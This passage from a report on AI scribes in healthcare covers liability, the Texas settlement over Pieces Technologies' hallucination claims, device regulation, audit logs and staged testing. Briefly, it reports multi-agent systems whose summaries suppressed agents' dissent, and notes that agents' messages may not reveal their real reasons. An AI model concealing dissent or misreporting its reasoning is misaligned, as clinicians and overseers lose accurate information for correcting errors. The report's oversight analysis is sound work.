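In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and it is less clear that software counts as a product. Gerke and colleagues (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, note that current AI transcription tools are not regulated as medical devices. This leaves hospitals and makers to ensure that the tools are safe, but it may also deprive makers of a defence. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether a device maker could use its federal authorisation to block injury claims, an argument that the maker of an unauthorised transcription tool could not make.

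### What contracts can change

Contracts between hospitals and makers often decide who pays for an error. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover certain losses of the other, and a liability cap limits how much that party can owe. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) advise healthcare organisations to negotiate AI licences carefully to reduce their own risk.

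Suppose a patient wins €300,000 from a hospital for negligence, and the contract caps the software maker's liability at the annual licence fee of €50,000. The hospital could recover at most that amount from the maker, even if the software was mainly at fault. If the contract also makes the hospital guarantee clinician review, the hospital could recover nothing, because an error in text that a clinician signed is evidence that the review failed.

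Such terms bind only the parties that agreed to them. Under the EU directive, a maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. It may still recover the cost from the hospital afterwards through an indemnity. The hospital could then have promised more careful review than its schedule allows, in a contract its clinicians never saw.

### Pieces Technologies and the Texas attorney general

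A software maker can also face legal action when no patient has been harmed. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' condition and treatment for staff in at least four major Texas hospitals. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General found in September 2024 that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

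The claimed rate of severe hallucinations was very low. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate was per summary, it implies that no more than about 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The company could also have got a low figure by defining "severe" narrowly or dividing by the number of statements rather than summaries, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the company calculated it.

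Under the settlement, Pieces must explain in its marketing what its metrics mean and how it calculates them (State AG Report), or have an independent auditor substantiate them (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). It must also disclose known risks of error. In return, the state gave up its claims that the company's accuracy figures had broken Texas's law against deceptive trade practices (Holland & Knight, 2024).

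Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years, which would take it to about 2029, and that the attorney general could rescind it on request after one year. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, the company also objected that the agreement carried no financial penalty and did not mention safety, and that the industry had no common way to classify hallucinations.

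The last objection is fair, since hallucination rates depend heavily on the review standard, but that is also a reason not to advertise a rate without explaining it. The settlement shows that a maker can be accountable to the state for accuracy claims that a single hospital would find very hard to check. It didn't establish the true error rate or whether any patient was harmed.

### Records that let someone trace an error

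None of the three cases can be judged fairly if the signed note is the only surviving record. The invented examination would look like the clinician's own lie, and the lost dissent would look like ordinary bad judgement. The table lists what an investigator would need.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the recording or transcript, and everything from the chart that went into the prompt | Whether the model ever had the allergy |
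| Versions of the model, prompts and settings | Whether the maker changed something shortly before the error |
| Agent exchanges | Whether an agent objected, and what happened to its objection |
| The draft and any automated flags | Whether the software or the clinician wrote "heart sounds normal" |
| Edits, with times | What the clinician changed, and what they left |
| Signature, with name and time | Who approved the text, and how long after the visit |

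The hospital has to save the draft itself, because running the software again may not reproduce it. Healthcare Dive notes that an AI scribe can write a different note from the same visit each time. The version numbers are still useful for finding other patients whose notes came from the faulty set-up.

The messages agents send each other are the easiest record to overlook, because clinicians don't normally see them. Zhu and colleagues could identify suppressed views only because they had the systems' full logs, and they warn that acting on summaries that conceal dissent may be unsafe. Software can help search such logs, but a person would still have to read what it flags. In 400 checks against clinicians' judgement, their automated auditor missed six failures and raised 48 false alarms. The messages also show only what each agent wrote, which may not be the real reason for its answer.

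An edit log can't show that someone read a note. A hospital could record how long each note stayed open, but it would have to monitor its staff closely and still couldn't tell whether they had read the note carefully or left it open while they took a break.

#### The privacy cost

Keeping everything would create a large store of private material. A recording can include a spouse's illness, another patient's treatment or a remark that has no place in the record, so anyone who stole it would get far more than the note. Patients might also refuse scribes more often if they knew that clinics kept the audio for years. In the UK survey, 63% of GPs using scribes routinely asked for consent, and most of those GPs said that no more than a tenth of patients declined.

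Patients may not be able to get the recordings. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's legal fight for the recording of a telehealth visit. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington State judge, in one of the first American rulings on the question, treated exam-room audio as administrative material, much like handwritten notes. Under such a ruling, the patient has no right to a copy even if the clinic's recording is the best evidence of what someone said.

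Deleting recordings protects privacy but can leave both sides of a lawsuit without proof. Under the EU directive, patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The final limit is generally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. If a scribe deletes its audio within days, no recording will be left to disclose. The directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case, so a patient who sues the maker may need a separate order under national law to get the hospital's logs.

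Some records are more private than others, so a hospital doesn't have to keep them all for the same time. Version numbers, signature times and a list of which chart fields the model received reveal little about the patient, so the hospital could keep them as long as the medical record. That list alone would show whether the model received the missing allergy. The draft mostly repeats what is in the signed note, so keeping it adds only a modest privacy risk. Audio, transcripts and agent exchanges are the most sensitive, and a hospital could delete them after a few months unless someone has reported an error. But it would lose the evidence for harm that is discovered later, such as the narrowed heart valve that nobody looked for.

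## What should be in place before and during use

Liability rules apply once an error has harmed somebody, but a hospital can prevent some of this harm by setting conditions before it switches a tool on and while clinicians use it. Some of these conditions are legal requirements for the hospital or the tool's maker. Others come from official or professional guidance, which a hospital can depart from if it has a good reason. A few are in neither law nor guidance, but the evidence in earlier sections supports them.

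### When drafting software becomes a medical device

The maker of a medical device has legal duties, which can include getting an independent assessment before sale, monitoring the product afterwards and reporting serious incidents. If the software isn't a device, most of the checking falls to the hospital. In the United States, Great Britain and the European Union, whether software counts as a device depends mainly on its intended use, so the same model can be a device in one product and not in another.

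#### The American rules

A tool that only transcribes clinical notes probably falls outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments falls within it unless an exclusion applies. Congress created an exclusion for decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The exclusion is law, but the interpretation is guidance. Software must meet four conditions:

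1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns. A single blood pressure reading is acceptable, but a continuous stream of glucose readings is a pattern.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

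A scribe that lists the new tablet, dehydration and anaemia as possible causes of the patient's dizziness, with the evidence for each, could meet all four. One that writes only "Start iron tablets" would probably fail the third.

Since January 2026, the FDA has not intended to enforce its device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its 2022 guidance clearly treated such software as a device, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains. The new policy is awkward for a language model, because it applies only if the model is right that no other option is appropriate.

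*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives an example close to clinical drafting. Under the new policy, software can turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, which the radiologist then finalises. If the software also analyses the scan, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. An alarm for a possible stroke is therefore a medical device. The FDA also recommends that software show clinicians which inputs are missing. For example, a scribe that suggests causes of dizziness should show when it has no sodium result.

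Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device. Software that drafts replies produces advice for patients, but its user is the clinician who edits the draft, so it can presumably qualify for the exclusion. That reasoning would not apply if the software sent the reply by itself.

#### The British and European rules

The MHRA has a lower threshold for what counts as a medical device. In Great Britain, a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician reviews every suggestion. If it provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for one, it is in class IIa and an independent body must certify it. Less consequential software devices are in class I and don't need that certificate.

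Marketing can also affect a product's device class. The MHRA's criteria for class IIa include claims that a product supports a clinician's diagnostic work, so a scribe that only summarises might need a certificate if its marketing makes such a claim. A plain scribe does not become a device because it occasionally hallucinates a diagnosis, although the MHRA expects device makers to reduce such risks through design before they resort to warnings.

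The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators may treat similar tools differently because of how companies market them, and that responsibility falls on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. Doctors and patient advocates also complain that the rules rely on doctors to judge products they are not trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. These are good objections, since a summary that omits an allergy can change treatment as much as a bad suggestion can. But putting every scribe in class I would still not require independent testing for any of them.

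The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, puts software meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for AI medical devices that need outside certification. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Neither date affects a scribe that isn't a medical device.

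The table applies these rules to software for the dizzy patient. It assumes that the maker intends the use and makes no other medical claims.

| Intended use | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the visit for the clinician to edit | Probably not a device | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| List possible causes and a suggested plan, with reasons | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Device | Device |
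| Warn that the patient may be having a stroke | Device | Device | Device |
| Order blood tests without approval | Device | Device | Device |

A hospital can move to a lower row of this table without buying anything new. A vendor may add a "suggested plan" button in an update, or a clinician may save a template that asks for possible diagnoses. Under the MHRA guidance, using a product in a way its manufacturer didn't intend doesn't by itself give it a new purpose. The scribe could therefore remain unregulated while a clinic uses it for advice that nobody has tested.

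### What review and disclosure laws assume

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the message.

This exemption assumes that review makes a draft as reliable as a clinician's own message. In Biro's simulation, the physicians had reviewed every faulty reply they sent, so none of those replies would have needed a notice. The law does give clinics a reason to have someone review drafts, which may protect patients more than a notice would. But it sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the clinician to check the chart.

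Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record. They must review the records that AI creates, following Texas Medical Board standards, and must still tell patients that they use AI. A scribe that only summarises may fall outside this rule, so adding suggested plans can change the clinic's duties as well as the maker's.

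The FDA's fourth condition is the closest to a test of whether review can work, since it covers both the evidence the clinician has and the time available. But it applies to recommendations, not to ordinary notes, even though a GP with 26 notes to check may have no more time per note than a doctor making an urgent decision.

In England, clinicians don't need a patient's opt-in consent to use an AI scribe for direct care. NHS guidance recommends telling patients at the start of the session, according to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

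### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, published those findings in July. It had commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 accounts from people who chose to respond to a separate survey. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its accuracy, and 81% would like clinicians to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent.

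One patient who worked in healthcare found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to point it out. Other patients worried about regional accents and speech differences. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that one AI scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had ruled out. Another recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

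The 44 volunteers' accounts show that some errors get past clinicians in ordinary care, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Patients can help catch errors, but only if they see the text and know enough to recognise the mistake.

Stanciuc also reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that none is regulated as a medical device. The MHRA's guidance exempts particular uses, not scribes in general. If any of the 27 suggests diagnoses, it should be regulated.

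Healthwatch England recommends that clinics tell patients about scribes when they book, and that clinicians switch the scribes off for sensitive topics on request. It also wants regulators to agree on how staff should check summaries and where patients can take complaints. England's health safety investigator announced its own investigation on 6 August, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

### What official guidance adds

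England has two clinical safety standards for health software: DCB0129 for the maker and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the product. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and apply whether or not the product is a medical device. Under DCB0160, a hospital has to keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the hospital is doing about it. It also needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

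NHS England's other requests are mostly guidance. Hospitals should appoint a clinical safety officer, train staff, audit notes and check that the scribe works for people with different accents. They should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the maker. Pilots can last up to four months and don't excuse a supplier from the usual requirements.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, recommends clinician review. It also recommends contracts that let the hospital audit the supplier and deal with new risks when the AI model changes. Such terms are useful because a hospital can't retest after an update it doesn't know about.

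NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, and doesn't endorse the products. A listing on the registry therefore doesn't replace a local test.

Official approval can mislead buyers. Ontario approved 20 scribe vendors although its evaluators had found inaccurate notes from most of them, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The tests used two simulated consultations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that nine vendors' scribes hallucinated, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Two consultations are too few to measure an error rate, but the results showed that the products needed more testing.

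CP24 (2026) reports that the scoring had given relatively little weight to accuracy and that users did not have to confirm that they had checked a note. The responsible minister replied that humans were still part of the process. The auditor recommended that the software require confirmation, which would at least record that someone claims to have checked.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that includes health systems and technology companies, published voluntary joint guidance. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and staff training. These topics are sensible, but a hospital still has to decide how many errors it will accept and how much time reviewers need.

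### How much should hospitals require?

Heavy requirements are hard on small practices, which can't easily afford a large evaluation, and on clinicians, who go on writing notes late and tired while they wait for approval. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) point out in *AI Scribes* that burnout and mental overload also contribute to errors, which scribes may help to reduce. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* urges the FDA not to create barriers to decision support software.

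Existing records also contain errors. In an earlier Healthwatch England survey, one in four adults had spotted errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. A hospital that demands error-free text from an AI scribe but never checks its clinicians' notes could reject the more accurate option.

Some people think training and ordinary review are enough. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies found in Ontario a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and humans review the notes. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe maker Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Such training has not yet been shown to help, and Heidi would gain if regulators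 left the matter to its customers.

Clinician satisfaction is a poor reason to skip testing. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 55% of GPs who used scribes rated the output as better than standard notes, even though about a third of users saw errors often or always. A note can be fuller and better organised than a standard one but still contain a wrong dose.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro accept that scribes reduce the burden of documentation but call their safety an urgent unanswered question. They cite a Korean drafting system whose output experts mostly rated positively. The same experts thought that about one in six of its pre-anaesthesia assessments would have a negative effect on clinical decisions, which an average satisfaction score would not show.

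Like Raka and colleagues, they argue that writing a note helps clinicians to think. A doctor who leaves the writing to a scribe might not notice that a patient's dizziness began before they started a new tablet, and a workload survey can't detect the oversight. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* found only six real-world studies among 1,450 records, and these seldom covered errors or fabricated content.

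These arguments support testing in proportion to the risk. A tool that rewords appointment instructions needs much less testing than one that writes discharge medication lists.

### A staged introduction

The table lists the main precautions in order and labels the basis for each. "Evidence" means the studies support the precaution. No trial has tested the whole sequence.

| Stage | What should be in place | Basis |
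|---|---|---|
| Before testing | A written list of permitted uses and exclusions | Guidance and evidence |
| | A hazard log and safety case | Law in England |
| | A published review standard and a limit on severe errors | Evidence |
| Silent test | Drafts from local records that don't affect care | Evidence |
| Pilot | Clinician review of every draft | Guidance, and law for some uses |
| | Named reviewers with time to check | Evidence |
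| Routine use | Regular audits of a random sample | Guidance |
| | Incident reports | Guidance, and law for device makers |
| | Retesting after model changes | Guidance and evidence |
| | A rule for stopping | Evidence |

#### Before the first draft

The list of permitted uses should name the types of document, the users and the clinics. A hospital might begin with routine adult appointments and leave out visits with an interpreter, where scribes can repeat the interpreter's mistakes. It could also exclude conversations about domestic abuse, because only 23% of people in Healthwatch England's poll would be comfortable with a scribe in them, compared with 48% for a routine health check. The hospital should switch off suggested diagnoses unless it has checked their legal status and tested them separately.

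The review standard needs examples as well as definitions, because the choice of standard can change an error rate severalfold. A hospital could call an error severe if it might change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, as Asgari and colleagues did. Publishing the standard before the test stops anyone from redefining "severe" after seeing the results.

#### Testing without affecting care

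*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, a test system separate from the live record, that the team built at Johns Hopkins University. They loaded it with 6,941 real messages from 497 older patients. Staff could try different prompts and read the draft replies without any risk of sending one.

The highest estimate of the running cost was about 4.4 cents a message, or roughly $300 for the whole set. Some drafts were long and generic and didn't address the patient's concern. Clinicians who saw the system wanted more information about the patient to judge the output. Gleason and colleagues tested whether the system worked but did not measure the drafts' accuracy.

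The software that removed names and other identifying details missed four in a test on 110 items, so the researchers still treated every message as confidential. A hospital copying this approach should keep the messages inside its own secure network.

To test a scribe, the hospital could record visits with patients' permission and have the scribe draft notes while clinicians write their own as usual. Reviewers would then compare both sets of notes with the recordings. This takes more work than a satisfaction survey, but it would show whether the scribe improves on current practice.

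#### How many clean drafts are enough?

Suppose a hospital wants to be confident that fewer than 1% of drafts contain a severe error. It checks a random sample and finds none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no severe errors in *n* independent drafts would be

0.99^n.

The hospital wants this chance to be at most 5%, so it solves

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

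The hospital therefore needs 299 drafts without a severe error. Finding none in 50 would be much less reassuring, because that result is compatible with a rate of nearly 6%. If the hospital plans for 299 and finds one severe error, it hasn't met the target. To allow for one error, it would have needed to plan a sample of 473.

Finding no severe errors in 299 drafts doesn't prove that the tool is safe, because the true rate could still be just below 1%. At that rate, a service that writes 20,000 notes each month would produce almost 200 with severe errors. The result also applies only to the kinds of visit in the sample. If only 15 of the 299 visits had an interpreter, the rate for visits with an interpreter could still be as high as 18%.

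The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they noticed only a third, as in Biro's simulation, finding no severe errors in 299 drafts would show only that the true rate is below about 3%. The hospital would need 898 such drafts to establish the original 1% limit. Improving reviewers' detection of errors would take less effort than reviewing three times as many drafts.

The hospital must also decide whether its limit on serious errors applies to drafts or signed notes. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot found a serious error in 5.3% of drafts, so the scribe they tested would fail a 1% limit for drafts. A hospital might still accept it if clinicians reliably corrected the errors, but it would have to check signed notes to know whether they did.

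#### Reviewers with time to check

At ten minutes each, checking 299 drafts takes about 50 hours. The hospital should name the reviewers and free them from other duties. Reviewers need access to the recording or source record, and they shouldn't check their own notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random samples of their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submission. Self-audit is easy to organise, but clinicians may miss the same errors they missed when signing the notes.

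During the pilot, the clinicians using the tool need time as well, so managers shouldn't fill every minute it saves with extra appointments.

#### Audits and incident reports

After the pilot, the hospital should keep auditing random samples of drafts, to see how the software performs, and the matching signed notes, to see what clinicians correct. If the scribe deletes recordings within days, reviewers need to choose the sample before then and, with patients' permission, arrange to keep its recordings.

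Incident reports catch problems that a small sample misses, such as a drug name that the scribe gets wrong only in one specialty. Patients should be able to file them too. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since it may rise when staff become better at noticing errors and fall when they stop reading the drafts. NHS England says hospitals in England should report safety concerns to the national patient safety system and problems with medical devices to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

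#### Retesting after a change

A new model or prompt can make an old test result irrelevant. The hospital can keep a fixed set of recordings and source records, with the errors that matter already listed, and run it through each new version. This quickly shows whether the update has broken something that used to work. After a major change, the hospital also needs to check a fresh random sample, because the new version may make different mistakes.

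The contract should require the vendor to announce changes in advance and, where possible, let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one. If the vendor can't offer that, the hospital can limit the new version to low-risk documents until testing is finished.

#### When to stop

A stopping rule is most useful if the hospital agrees on it before anyone depends on the tool. For example, the hospital could pause the scribe if a monthly audit of 100 random drafts finds three or more severe errors. This rule would trigger a pause in about 88% of months if the true rate of severe errors were 5%, and in about 8% of months if it were 1%.

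An 8% chance of a false alarm each month means about a 63% chance of at least one in a year. A pause should therefore start an investigation instead of automatically ending the contract. The hospital could check more drafts, look for a common cause and resume use in unaffected clinics. Some errors justify acting after a single case. If a scribe puts one patient's medication in another patient's record, the hospital should switch off the affected function until it finds the cause.

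Clinicians also need a way to work without the tool. A clinic that has used all the time the scribe saved to see more patients can't return to typing notes without running late, so its managers will be reluctant to pause the scribe. The hospital should plan shorter clinic lists for days without the scribe, and give a named safety officer the authority to stop it without asking the people whose targets depend on it.
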